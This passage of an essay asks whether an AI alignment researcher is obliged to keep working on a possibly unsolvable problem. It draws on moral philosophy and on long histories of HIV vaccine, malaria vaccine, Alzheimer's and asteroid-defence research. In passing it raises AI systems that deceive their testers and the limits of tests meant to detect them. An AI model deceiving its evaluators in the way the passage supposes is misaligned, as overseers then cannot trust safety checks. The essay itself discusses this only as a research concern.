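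The limit seems to depend partly on a person's role. Hartford discusses the film *Force Majeure*, in which Tomas runs from what looks like a deadly avalanche and leaves his wife and two young children behind. His wife has good reason to resent him for this, but she would have no reason to resent a waiter who ran from the same danger. Professional roles can have a similar effect. For example, many people blamed the captain of the *Costa Concordia* for escaping in a lifeboat while passengers were still on board.

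A researcher who is still applying for a job can reasonably refuse some sacrifices that she could not reasonably refuse after taking a job in which other people relied on her.

Even if the alignment job is in the same city as the hospital and pays about as well, she may still dread it. Most of her experiments would fail, she might publish little for years, and she would spend her days thinking about catastrophe. In *Cost and psychological difficulty*, McElwee argues that psychological difficulty makes morality more demanding, apart from any loss of welfare. He uses this difficulty to explain why people may favour themselves over others, loved ones over strangers, and their short-term good over their long-term good.

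The last of these is probably the best evidence for his view. Someone who puts off going to the dentist may suffer months of toothache to avoid an unpleasant hour. Going would leave him better off, so it hardly seems a sacrifice, but it is still difficult for him. A defender of the usual view could reply that fear is itself bad for him, and that difficulty makes a duty more demanding only by adding harms like this. The two views will often agree in practice, because people seldom find something very hard without also suffering from it.

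Both views must account for people who can't bring themselves to do what they should. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, describes Messy Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness, and he could easily take it there if he were willing. Few people would say that his selfishness leaves him free to keep dumping. Estlund then imagines a queue of people behind Bill with the same excuse. Even if the queue included every human being, nobody's excuse would be better than Bill's.

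This counts against a researcher who says she can't bring herself to work on something so discouraging, but not every such researcher is like Bill. She may refuse if a year of alignment research would make her seriously depressed, because she would be giving up her health. She has a much weaker reason to refuse if the work would merely bore her.

### How likely success has to be

Most moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". Lawford-Smith proposes something more lenient in *Non-ideal accessibility* (2012), namely that "ought" implies roughly "probably succeeding if you try". An outcome *S* is accessible to a person, in this sense, if

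P(*S* | *A*) > *z*,

where *A* is whichever of her possible actions gives *S* the best chance, and *z* is a threshold. If the outcome isn't accessible, she has no duty to bring it about. The best available evidence determines the probability, so the researcher can't escape a duty just by feeling pessimistic.

Lawford-Smith thinks the threshold should depend on what is at stake. Suppose you have a 40 percent chance of finishing a marathon if you try. If your colleagues will give $1,000 to charity when you finish, the threshold might be 80 percent, so you have no duty to run. If a kidnapper will torture and kill four of your friends unless you finish, the threshold might be 20 percent, so you do have a duty. But she notes that people try harder when more depends on it. You might run until you collapsed to save your friends, which would raise your chance above 40 percent.

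This is hard to apply to alignment without knowing how quickly the threshold falls, and Lawford-Smith gives no formula. If it falls in proportion to the number of lives at stake, a threshold of 20 percent for four lives becomes one in ten billion for eight billion lives. The most pessimistic estimate from the model of problems of unknown difficulty, about one in 2.5 million for a year's work, is far above that. But under such a threshold, people must act whenever they can expect to save at least 0.8 of a life. That is a calculation of expected benefits, and anybody who distrusts tiny chances of enormous benefits will distrust it too. If the threshold instead never falls below, say, 1 percent, no individual has a duty to solve alignment, whatever the danger.

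The researcher's choice doesn't depend on which version is right. Both concern a duty to solve the problem, but if she takes the alignment job, she will very probably complete a year of competent research. Lawford-Smith's principle therefore can't show that she has no duty to do that research. Poor odds of a solution can count against that duty only by making the year less worthwhile.

Estlund denies that "ought implies reasonably likely", arguing that a requirement doesn't lapse just because nobody is likely to meet it. He says there is almost no chance that he will dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, but he could easily do it. In the same way, a rule against nepotism in government hiring isn't mistaken just because officials will keep giving jobs to their cousins.

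The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests, because they are mostly discussing different probabilities. Estlund is unlikely to dance because he won't try, whereas Lawford-Smith asks how likely you are to succeed if you do try. Alignment may be unlikely in both senses. A company that says its rivals will never delay a release is predicting what they will choose, and Estlund's argument shows that this prediction doesn't excuse the rivals from a duty to delay. But a researcher who says her experiments will fail is predicting what will happen however hard she tries, and Estlund's argument gives no reason to ignore that prediction.

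He also concedes that likelihood matters when people choose practical goals, because pursuing something that will never happen can be wasteful or even disastrous. He is defending high standards of justice, not plans to meet them regardless of the consequences. The researcher is choosing a plan for her own career, so she should take the odds into account.

Sometimes the relevant probability is how likely the researcher is to follow through. Estlund borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to accept a request to review a manuscript and then write the review. But he knows he would put it off indefinitely, and given that, he ought to decline. Estlund thinks both judgements are correct, and that the professor still fails in his duty when he declines. Similarly, if the researcher knows she would leave the alignment team after two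 months, she should let the runner-up have the post, but that wouldn't show that she was right not to stay.

Lawford-Smith's account applies similarly to people who won't do the best thing. If Peter ought to give 10 percent of his salary to charity but will give at most 9 percent, he ought to give 9 rather than 8. So even if the researcher wrongly refuses to work on alignment, she should still take the hospital job rather than the capabilities job.

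#### The rule of 100 failures

Doctors have tried to define when the odds of success are too poor to justify treatment. In *Medical Futility* (1990), Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it has been useless in the last 100 cases, judging by their own experience, their colleagues' experience or published data. Doctors could then withhold the treatment without the family's consent.

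If a treatment fails 100 times in a row, doctors can be fairly confident that it works in no more than about 3 percent of cases, though not that it never works. A treatment with a 3 percent success rate would fail 100 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time. Schneiderman and his colleagues thought 3 percent was low enough to call a treatment futile. They also proposed a separate test based on the quality of the result, under which a treatment is futile if it merely keeps a permanently unconscious patient alive.

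Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader argued in *The Problem with Futility* (1992) that judgements that treatment is futile often present a choice about values as if it were a medical fact. Statistics may show that a patient has a 2 percent chance of survival, but they don't show whether that chance is worth taking. Doctors also have to decide which earlier patients were similar enough to the current one, since a treatment that failed in 100 people over 80 might work in a 30-year-old.

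These objections are even stronger for alignment. Nobody has a record of 100 completed attempts to align a system more capable than people, and the researcher's few months without progress don't count as a completed attempt. A fixed limit of 3 percent would also rule out much worthwhile research, because one person's year of work rarely has a 3 percent chance of solving a major problem. A strict limit makes more sense for a treatment, since the patient may suffer without benefiting.

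The rule does suggest when to abandon a particular method. If a technique for detecting deception in AI systems had failed in 100 varied and careful tests, a team would have good reason to drop it. But the team would still have to find another way to detect deception, just as an oncologist who stops giving a useless drug still has a patient to look after.

### When success is impossible

The researcher also suspects that alignment may be too hard for anyone to solve. If it is, and "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to solve it. It is less clear whether people could still have a duty to keep working on it.

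In *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, Southwood and Wiens imagine a woman whom a repressive state will stone to death in 12 hours. The government is determined to do it, and would execute her immediately if anyone tried to help her escape. Everyone knows she has no chance. Many people would still feel bound to protest and lobby their governments, because they think it would be wrong to give up on her. Southwood and Wiens call duties of this kind "hopelessly utopian". They accept that nobody can have a duty to achieve what is plainly impossible, so they look for a duty to pursue her rescue that doesn't require achieving it.

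The obvious candidate is a duty to try. Southwood and Wiens say that you try to do something only if you intend to give yourself at least some chance of doing it, and that it is irrational to intend this when you know you have no chance. They admit that such an intention could have good effects, since aiming at a deadline you can't meet may make you less late. But they argue that you can't rationally form the intention for that reason. It follows that a laboratory director who knew alignment was impossible couldn't require her staff to try to solve it on the grounds that trying would keep up morale.

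A duty to approximate the goal would require people to achieve something similar enough to it. A country that can't abolish workplace discrimination may be able to reduce it greatly. But nothing similar enough to saving the woman is possible. People who settle for an approximation may also have given up on the goal.

Southwood and Wiens next consider a duty to do one's part. But one person's part may be useless if the others don't do theirs. Mixing paint for a house is pointless, for example, if the person who was going to paint it has gone home. A duty to do one's part therefore depends on what other people do, whereas the duty not to give up on the woman seems to bind each person regardless.

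The remaining candidate is what the philosopher Pablo Gilabert calls a dynamic duty, which requires people to change their circumstances so that they can do later what they can't do now. Someone who earns too little to give $1,000 a month to Oxfam might have a duty to find a better-paid job and then give that amount. This doesn't help in the woman's case because nobody can change the circumstances before she dies.

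Southwood and Wiens propose a duty to *devote* oneself to her rescue instead. People devote themselves to an outcome if they value it, act because of its value, and do things they think would help achieve it if it were possible. Lobbying governments would count, because it might save a prisoner under a less determined regime, but a vigil would be unlikely to save anyone even then. They argue that only actions like lobbying fully honour the woman's status as a person, so such actions can be a duty even though they will fail.

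This explanation is ingenious, but the example may be misleading. In real life nobody is completely certain that a government won't change its mind, so we are used to thinking that protests might work. If people were certain, a vigil that comforted her family might seem at least as respectful as a letter to a minister who would never read it.

The argument also depends on the difference between honouring a value and promoting it. To promote a value is to bring about more of what is valuable. Southwood and Wiens deny that reasons to promote a value could ever require people to devote themselves to an impossible goal. If nobody can end factory farming, people who want less animal suffering can work for better conditions on farms. Even a duty to honour something isn't always decisive. If people could greatly reduce racial discrimination only by giving up on eradicating it, they should reduce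 it.

Preventing an AI catastrophe is mainly a matter of promoting a value, since the point is to keep people alive. If somebody proved that alignment was impossible, the researcher would have no duty to keep working on it just to show respect for the people in danger. She would have much more reason to help stop companies from building systems that nobody could align. The impossibility of alignment would fully excuse her from trying to solve it, but it would be a very bad reason to take the capabilities job.

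At present, though, alignment is not a hopeless case in Southwood and Wiens's sense. Southwood and Wiens call an outcome "manifestly unattainable" only if people know they are certain to fail even if they keep trying, and they distinguish this from a low but real chance of success. The researcher suspects alignment is impossible, as some people have argued, but she doesn't know it, so she can rationally try. She can also aim at an approximation, such as a reliable way to control systems somewhat less capable than the most dangerous ones. The duties to try and to approximate failed to explain what people might owe the condemned woman, but that is no reason to reject them here.

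A researcher can certainly say that she can't solve the problem alone. Estlund describes two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor plays golf instead, and would have done so whatever the other did. Neither seems to have broken an obligation, because Slice shouldn't cut if nobody will stitch and Patch has no wound to stitch, yet the patient seems to have a serious complaint.

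Estlund suggests that morality can require a combination of acts from two people without requiring either to do her part if the other won't do hers, which he calls a plural requirement. Suppose an alignment method needs a mathematician and an engineer, and neither can make progress without the other. If both take jobs elsewhere, each can truthfully say that her own work would have been useless. But either could have asked the other to work with her. A researcher who can't solve a problem alone therefore has reason to look for colleagues before she decides to do something else.

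### Duties short of a solution

If the researcher has a duty, then, it is to do something short of producing a solution. For example, she could try to solve the problem, help find out whether it has a solution, or make it easier for others to solve later.

Of these, trying depends most on her own talent. On Southwood and Wiens's account, it also requires her to intend to give herself some chance of success, so being employed on an alignment team isn't enough. Someone who chooses projects only because they are easy to publish isn't trying to solve alignment, however many hours she works. A duty to try can also end. If a year's trial suggested that she added very little, "it's too hard for me" would become a good reason to take a hospital job.

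Finding out whether a problem can be solved is a different task from solving it. For more than two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences was receiving so many false solutions that it refused to examine more. It had good reason to, but nobody knew the task was impossible until 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann's work on the number pi proved it. After that, no informed person could rationally keep trying.

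A proof that alignment is impossible would be very valuable, because it would give governments a much stronger reason to forbid the most dangerous systems. A more limited result could also help, such as a proof that one kind of test can never detect a deceptive system. The suspicion that nobody can solve alignment is therefore an odd reason for someone with the right mathematical skills to leave the field, since she could try to prove it. She might not succeed, but the attempt could show which assumptions an impossibility argument needs and whether real systems satisfy them.

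The closest thing to Gilabert's dynamic duty in alignment is making later success more likely. The researcher could build software that lets other people test their ideas faster, or collect examples of AI systems misbehaving. Someone with no original ideas about alignment may be very good at some of this work. It wouldn't be pointless even if a solution were unlikely in the researcher's lifetime, as long as other people have time to use it.

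Some of this would take too little effort or sacrifice to excuse her from doing it, even if she takes the hospital job. She has already spent several months on approaches that didn't work. Writing down what she tried and why she thinks it failed might take her a week, and it could save somebody else from spending months on the same approaches.

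## How medical research justified going on after decades of failure

Medical researchers have published thousands of accounts of approaches that didn't work. Some spent their whole careers trying to develop an HIV vaccine or a drug to halt Alzheimer's disease, and retired without succeeding. Others spent decades on a malaria vaccine and got one that works moderately well. Some of their reasons for carrying on were much better than others, and they also abandoned a good deal of work along the way, so they are imperfect examples for anyone thinking of giving up on a hard problem.

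### HIV vaccines

On 23 April 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, according to a copy of her statement that a health official sent to colleagues (McGinnis, 1984). The science journalist Judith Randal doubted this in a column for MIT Technology Review, and more than forty years later, nobody has a vaccine that works well. Michigan Public (2025) reports that HIV evolves faster than any other known virus and can split into many variants inside one person, so antibodies against one variant may miss the next.

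The first large trials tested AIDSVAX, a vaccine made from a protein on the surface of HIV. It lowered the rate of infection by 0.1 percent among people in Bangkok who injected drugs and by 6 percent in a trial in North America and the Netherlands, according to *ALVAC-HIV and AIDSVAX B/E vaccination induce improved immune responses*.

In 2003 researchers in Thailand nevertheless began a trial called RV144, which used AIDSVAX as a booster after a second vaccine, ALVAC. *Vaccination with ALVAC and AIDSVAX to Prevent HIV-1 Infection in Thailand* (Rerks-Ngarm, Pitisuttithum and colleagues, 2009) reports the results. About half of the 16,402 volunteers received the vaccines and half a placebo. Over roughly three and a half years, 56 people in the vaccine group and 76 in the placebo group caught HIV. The efficacy was therefore 26 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p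 = 0.08). Blood samples showed that seven of these people, five of them in the vaccine group, already had HIV when they enrolled. Without them the counts were 51 and 74, the efficacy was 31 percent, and the result was just significant (p = 0.04). A third analysis, which included only people who had received every dose on schedule, again gave an efficacy of 26 percent, and the result was far from significant.

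i-Base's *Thai HIV Vaccine Trial results presented and published* recounts how the investigators first announced only the favourable analysis and activists accused them of cherry-picking. The charge is partly unfair. The investigators had chosen that analysis as the main one five months before they learned who had received the vaccine, and it left out seven people who were already infected, whom the vaccine could not have protected. But a success that depends on seven people out of 16,000 is fragile, and the investigators should have announced all three results together.

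Researchers next tried a similar combination against the strain of HIV common in southern Africa. Gray, Bekker and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccine Efficacy of ALVAC-HIV and Bivalent Subtype C gp120/MF59 in Adults*, report on HVTN 702, a trial of 5,404 South Africans that started in 2016. Over two years, 138 people in the vaccine group and 133 in the placebo group caught HIV.

#### How a trial team decides to stop

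The HVTN 702 team had agreed in advance to stop for lack of benefit if the 95 percent confidence interval for efficacy, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, reached below zero and lay entirely below 40 percent. At least 60 percent of the volunteers also had to have reached their 18.5-month visit, so that the team wouldn't miss a benefit that took time to appear. The trial met these conditions in January 2020, and the vaccinations stopped. In the published results, the interval runs from about −30 to 19 percent, which rules out the 50 percent efficacy the team had hoped for.

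RV144 had a different rule, which called for stopping early if the "conditional power" fell below 10 percent. Conditional power is the chance that a trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a trial is large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit its designers expect, and halfway through, both groups have had the same number of infections. The conditional power is about 32 percent if the vaccine is as good as the designers expected, but about 0.3 percent if it does nothing. People who make different assumptions could therefore disagree about whether to continue, even with the same data, which is why trial teams set the rule beforehand and ask an independent board to review the data.

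Researchers can use such rules to decide when to drop a vaccine, but nobody has a comparable rule for when to give up on a disease. After Johnson & Johnson's HIV vaccine failed in young African women in 2021, the company continued with a larger trial of a related vaccine, Citeline reported, and had to stop it for futility too in January 2023.

Earlier milestones can also mislead. The South African vaccine entered its large trial because it had produced strong immune responses in a small one. It produced them again in the large trial but did not reduce infections. The early result was misleading because scientists didn't know which immune responses prevent infection. An alignment researcher who celebrates when a model passes a safety test may be making the same mistake if nobody knows whether passing means the model is safe.

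#### A substitute arrives

Meanwhile, other researchers found a drug that does most of what people wanted from a vaccine. Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection. In the PURPOSE 1 trial, published in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received it caught HIV, while 16 of the 1,068 taking a standard daily pill did. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for HIV prevention in June 2025.

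A few weeks earlier, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had told its two main HIV vaccine consortia, at Duke University and Scripps Research, that it would not renew their funding. Officials said the government had decided "to go with currently available approaches to eliminate HIV", according to Healthbeat's *Trump administration is ending multiple HIV vaccine studies, scientists and officials say* (2025). The consortia received about $67 million a year, which AVAC, an HIV-prevention group, puts at a tenth of the world's spending on HIV vaccine research.

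This decision was not based on a futility analysis. The consortia were working on vaccines meant to make the body produce broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many variants of the virus at once. *HIV vaccine research funding faces an uncertain future* (Abboud, 2025) describes trials published that May in which such vaccines achieved the first step, activating the rare immune cells that could eventually make these antibodies.

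Still, the argument from substitutes is a serious one. Manufacturers have promised generic lenacapavir for about $40 per person per year from 2027. At that price, $67 million would buy a year's supply for almost 1.7 million people, not counting the cost of reaching them. The PURPOSE 1 team estimated that 2.4 percent of women like their volunteers would catch HIV each year without the drug. If the same were true of these 1.7 million people, the drug would prevent about 40,000 infections a year. Vaccine researchers can reply that people have to keep coming back for injections, and that many experts think only a vaccine or a cure can end the epidemic. But they can no longer say, as they could in 1984, that people have no alternative.

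The argument is good only if the money goes to the alternative. NDTV Profit's *HIV, TB Vaccine Research In Limbo As Trump Administration Delays Funding Renewals* reports that the government was also making steep cuts to foreign aid for fighting HIV. NPR's *The near death -- and last-minute reprieve -- of a trial* (2026) describes how an earlier cut stopped a vaccine trial led by African scientists just before its first volunteers enrolled, though the trial later got a reprieve. The government also delayed renewing its HIV trial networks for months. Hull (2026), in *Ensuring the future of clinical trials networks*, reports that the NIH published the funding notices that November.

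The science has since become less encouraging. A trial reported in 2026 injected people with two broadly neutralising antibodies every six months. The injections did not reduce infections, and the local viruses were unexpectedly resistant to the antibodies. AVAC's *The State of HIV Prevention* raises the question of whether to give up on such antibodies for prevention. A vaccine might produce a wider mix of antibodies than the two in the trial, so the result doesn't rule out the consortia's approach, but it makes that approach look harder than it did when they lost their funding.

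For a problem with a deadline, the most worrying thing about the search for an HIV vaccine is how long each attempt took. More than ten years passed between the announcement of the Thai result and the failure of its South African successor. Researchers with ten years to find a solution could not have finished even the follow-up. They would have had to test several rival ideas at once and accept that most of the money would go to ideas that failed.

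### Malaria vaccines

The malaria vaccine RTS,S took just as long but turned out better. *A Critical Review on Human Malaria and Schistosomiasis Vaccines* dates the approach to 1987, when the drug company now called GSK and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research were working on it. The vaccine joins part of a protein from the malaria parasite to a protein from the hepatitis B virus. Unlike the HIV researchers, its developers had an encouraging result within ten years. In 1997 they reported that one version had protected six of seven vaccinated volunteers who let infected mosquitoes bite them.

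The final large trial ran from 2009 to 2014 and enrolled 15,459 infants and young children at 11 sites in seven African countries. One group received three doses and a booster, another only the three doses, and a third received other vaccines for comparison. *Progress with viral vectored malaria vaccines* gives the efficacy over the following three to four years.

| Age at first dose | Booster | Efficacy against malaria (%) | Efficacy against severe malaria (%) |
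|---|---|---|---|
| 5–17 months | No | 28 | 1 |
| 5–17 months | Yes | 36 | 32 |
| 6–12 weeks | No | 18 | 10 (not significant) |
| 6–12 weeks | Yes | 26 | 17 |

The malaria vaccine's protection was much better at first and then faded. Although its efficacy was only 36 percent, *Malaria vaccines*, a history of the field, reports that four doses prevented 1,774 cases for every 1,000 children. The number can exceed 1,000 because children in the worst-affected areas catch malaria repeatedly.

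After these results, European regulators approved the vaccine, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not at first recommend it for routine use. Gosling and von Seidlein (2016), in *The Future of the RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine*, proposed giving up on routine childhood vaccination and using the vaccine's strong but brief protection in campaigns to eliminate malaria from places where it was already rare. The WHO instead tested routine use in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi from 2019, and recommended the vaccine in October 2021, 34 years after the project began. It later reported that deaths among children old enough to be eligible had fallen by 13 percent in areas with the vaccine compared with areas without it.

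In 2023 the WHO recommended a second vaccine, R21, from the University of Oxford. R21 uses the same parasite protein as RTS,S but packs more of it into each particle, and it costs less. In a trial of about 4,800 children in four African countries, its efficacy over the first year was 75 percent at sites where children received it just before the malaria season and 68 percent at the other sites. RTS,S had an efficacy of about 56 percent over a year in its own trial, but the two trials took place in different areas and at different times, so R21 may not be that much better. Its designers benefited from the decades of work on RTS,S.

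Malaria's death toll gave vaccine researchers a strong reason to continue. The RTS,S Clinical Trials Partnership cited an estimated 627,000 deaths in 2012, mostly of young African children, in *Efficacy and Safety of the RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine* (2014). The researchers had a weaker case that there was no substitute for a vaccine, since malaria deaths had fallen by an estimated 45 percent since 2000 without one, thanks largely to bed nets and better drugs. They argued that they still needed something new because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs. This was a sensible argument for developing a vaccine as a backup, which can be worth decades of work even when the main method is doing well.

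The malaria vaccine shows that an imperfect solution can be worth having, but it is less clear that this applies to AI. Malaria kills children one at a time, so a vaccine that prevents a third of cases helps a great many of them, and doctors can improve it as they go. If a single failure of alignment could kill everyone, a method that worked a third of the time would help, but not nearly enough. There was also no date after which a malaria vaccine would have come too late to be useful. Hundreds of thousands of children died in each year of delay, but the vaccine was worth just as much to those born afterwards.

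### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's researchers have had the worst record of the three. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 trials of 244 compounds between 2002 and 2012. Only one compound, memantine, won approval, which gives the well-known failure rate of 99.6 percent. Memantine eases symptoms but does not slow the disease.

The figure probably overstates how hopeless the work was. Many of the 244 compounds were still in early trials when the decade ended and had not had time to succeed. But only one of the 54 compounds that completed final-stage testing won approval, which is still a very low rate. The success rate for cancer drugs was 19 percent.

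Cummings and colleagues concluded that Alzheimer's research needed more support, though someone could take these numbers as a reason to spend the money on cancer instead. They pointed out that 44 million people had dementia from the disease, that the number might pass 100 million by 2050, and that researchers were running only 108 Alzheimer's trials, compared with 1,438 for cancer. Their argument is fair if more trials would raise the success rate, but poor if the trials were failing because nobody understood the disease, since additional trials would then mostly fail too.

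Critics think Alzheimer's researchers put too much faith in one idea, the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Cummings and colleagues found that, of 146 compounds meant to change the course of the disease, 70 targeted amyloid and only 13 targeted tau, another protein that builds up in patients' brains. They also put amyloid's share of trials of such compounds at two-thirds, but that figure seems to include every trial of a small-molecule drug, whatever its target. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT that scientists with other theories had struggled for decades to get grants and publish in leading journals, because believers in amyloid reviewed their work.

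The amyloid hypothesis was reasonable. People with certain rare mutations that increase amyloid develop Alzheimer's in middle age, and an Icelandic mutation that reduces it seems to protect its carriers. Supporters explained each failed trial by saying that the drug was too weak or that doctors had given it too late. Such explanations can be true, but someone who can explain every failure this way will never abandon the hypothesis.

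Two antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, eventually slowed Alzheimer's disease. In the main trial of lecanemab, published in 2023, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, the drug group worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66, so decline was 27 percent slower with the drug. Patients and their families may not notice a difference of 0.45 points, and about one in eight people on the drug had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. Donanemab slowed decline by about 29 percent on the same scale.

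Supporters say these results show that removing amyloid helps, as they had predicted. Critics reply that if amyloid were the main cause, removing most of it should help much more. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* harshly criticizes the antibodies, but it argues that drugs with other targets have also failed to change the course of the disease. So it is hard to show that researchers would have found a cure by looking elsewhere. The better criticism is that nobody could have known this without looking, and that a field with so little success in any direction should have pursued a wider range of approaches.

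HIV vaccine researchers may be running the same risk. According to Abboud, they came to agree after the earlier failures that broadly neutralising antibodies were the most promising approach. Concentrating on the best idea makes sense for each laboratory, but it can leave the whole field with nothing if the idea is wrong. A deadline increases the danger because there may be no time to start again. This gives the researcher a reason to prefer an alignment project that few others are pursuing, even if she thinks a more popular one is slightly more likely to work.

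### Moral reasons and institutional interests

People who defended this research usually mentioned the burden of disease first. This is a moral reason, and they were clearly right that millions of people were suffering. But it supports anything that would reduce the suffering. A researcher who wants an HIV vaccine because HIV kills more than 500,000 people a year has the same reason to want lenacapavir in every clinic, and should be willing to give up her own grant if the money would do more good spent on the drug.

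Knowledge from failures is a moral reason to continue only when it changes what people do next. Blood samples from RV144, the Thai trial, suggested that antibodies to one region of the virus's surface protein were associated with a lower risk of infection. When the South African vaccine failed, Gray and colleagues could point out that it had produced a weaker antibody response to that region than the Thai vaccine. They couldn't tell whether this caused the failure, because the trials also differed in the virus, the volunteers and the rate of exposure. Researchers therefore learned something from the two trials, but less than one might expect from over 21,000 volunteers.

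Dennis Burton, who led the Scripps consortium, also cited useful by-products, telling Abboud that advances in HIV vaccine research were a major reason scientists could produce a COVID-19 vaccine so quickly. If he is right, the by-products may have saved more lives than an HIV vaccine would have by now. But this is a better reason to value past work than to fund more of it, because nobody can predict the next by-product. By-products of alignment research can also do harm, as when a method for teaching AI systems what people want helped start the commercial chatbot race.

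Burton also warned that stopping could "sabotage a lot of investment" the NIH had already made. Past spending is not in itself a reason to continue, because the money is gone either way. It matters only if the earlier work means that success would now cost little. The person best placed to judge this is often the one whose laboratory would close. Burton and his colleagues may well have been right about their progress, but they had staff to keep. IAVI, which published Abboud's article, develops HIV vaccines itself. Companies have patents and shareholders, and officials who want to cut a budget have an interest in calling a problem solved.

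When speakers have an interest in the conclusion, their argument may still be right, but there is reason to ask what result would have changed their minds, and to trust them more if they named that result before they saw the data. The HVTN 702 team named one for their vaccine in advance. Few people have done so for a whole research programme, in medicine or in alignment.

### Survivorship and the case of BACE inhibitors

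Appeals to past persistence usually mention the efforts that succeeded. *Nanomedicine-based technologies and novel biomarkers*, for example, cites cancer and heart disease to encourage Alzheimer's researchers, because successful treatments for those diseases also came after a period of learning. That is true, but many long periods of learning never led to a treatment. Looking only at the successes is survivorship bias, which makes persistence look more reliable than it is.

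The malaria vaccine SPf66, which the Colombian scientist Manuel Patarroyo developed in the 1980s, reduced the disease by 31 percent among Tanzanian children in a trial published in 1994. Later trials in the Gambia and Thailand found no clear protection, and researchers dropped it. Someone who wanted to persist with malaria vaccine research in 1994 could easily have chosen to work on SPf66.

Alzheimer's research provides the clearest example of a long effort that people were right to abandon. In 1999 scientists identified BACE1, an enzyme that the brain needs to make amyloid-beta. If the amyloid hypothesis was correct, a drug that blocked the enzyme should slow the disease, and several of the world's largest drug companies spent much of the next twenty years developing one.

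Merck's version, verubecestat, cut amyloid-beta in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60 percent, as intended, but it didn't help them. Merck stopped a trial in people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's in 2017, after an interim analysis found virtually no chance of a benefit. Supporters could still say that the patients had started treatment too late, so Merck continued a second trial in 1,454 people at an earlier stage. It stopped that trial in 2018, and people on the higher dose turned out to have declined faster than those on the placebo. Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and others ended their own trials of such drugs by 2019, some because patients' thinking had got worse.

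Further trials would have exposed more volunteers to drugs that seemed to harm them. The second trial was arguably justified, because it tested the best remaining explanation for the first one's failure. After that, the companies had little reason to think a third would go better. Some left the field or had already left, and *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer’s disease* names Pfizer as one that withdrew from Alzheimer's research altogether. Others kept working on the disease by different means. Lilly, for example, went on to develop donanemab.

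## How asteroid defence, nuclear waste and earthquake science treat unsolved problems

A drug trial usually shows within a few years whether a treatment works, but engineers who bury nuclear waste will never learn whether it stays contained for 100,000 years. Astronomers may spend whole careers looking for an asteroid on course to hit Earth when there isn't one. Both groups need a reason to think their work is worth doing that doesn't depend on seeing the outcome. Earthquake scientists also needed one after most of them gave up trying to predict when the next large earthquake would strike.

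### Asteroid defence

Nobody can stop asteroids from crossing Earth's orbit, but people can divide the work of protecting the planet into smaller jobs. Astronomers have to find the asteroids and calculate their paths, and engineers have to push any dangerous one off course. Each group can make progress without waiting for the other.

In 1998, at the request of Congress, NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal a couple of years late. In 2005 Congress passed a law setting a much harder target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. According to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, there are about 25,000 asteroids at least that large, and astronomers have found fewer than half.

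Money explains more of this delay than scientific difficulty does. Ground telescopes detect reflected sunlight, so they miss dark asteroids and those close to the Sun in the sky. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope NASA is building, will detect the asteroids' heat instead. According to Dreier (2022), in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, NASA took more than 15 years to commit to the project, at a price of $1.2 billion and with a launch by 2028. Shortly before committing, NASA abruptly cut the project's funding, which led to layoffs and raised the final cost. Universe Today gives September 2027 as the planned launch date. The telescope's six-metre sunshade arrived ahead of schedule in May 2026 at the company assembling the spacecraft, according to NASA JPL's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026). In October 2026, NASA (2026) reported that development was continuing.

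In September 2022 NASA tested a way to push an asteroid by crashing its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kilograms, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. To count as a success, the mission had to shorten Dimorphos's orbit by at least 73 seconds. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports that the orbit shortened by 33 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes. Debris flying off the surface added substantially to the push.

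DART's impact changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. If a similar asteroid heading for Earth got the same push ten years before arrival, its position would shift by roughly 2,600 kilometres, because a change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so one spacecraft might not be enough. With only a year's notice, the shift would be about 260 kilometres, so DART's method is of little use unless astronomers find the asteroid early.

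#### The alert over 2024 YR4

In December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit Earth in 2032. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), it was the first asteroid to trigger a formal warning to the United Nations' space office. Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* (2026) reports that the odds of an Earth impact peaked at 3.1 percent, the highest ever for such an asteroid, before new observations reduced them to zero.

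Odds like these often rise before they fall. Astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere in a long, thin region of space on the day of the possible impact, and Earth took up a small part of that region. Each new observation shrank the region, so as long as Earth was still inside, it filled a larger share and the odds rose. Eventually the region no longer included Earth, and the odds fell.

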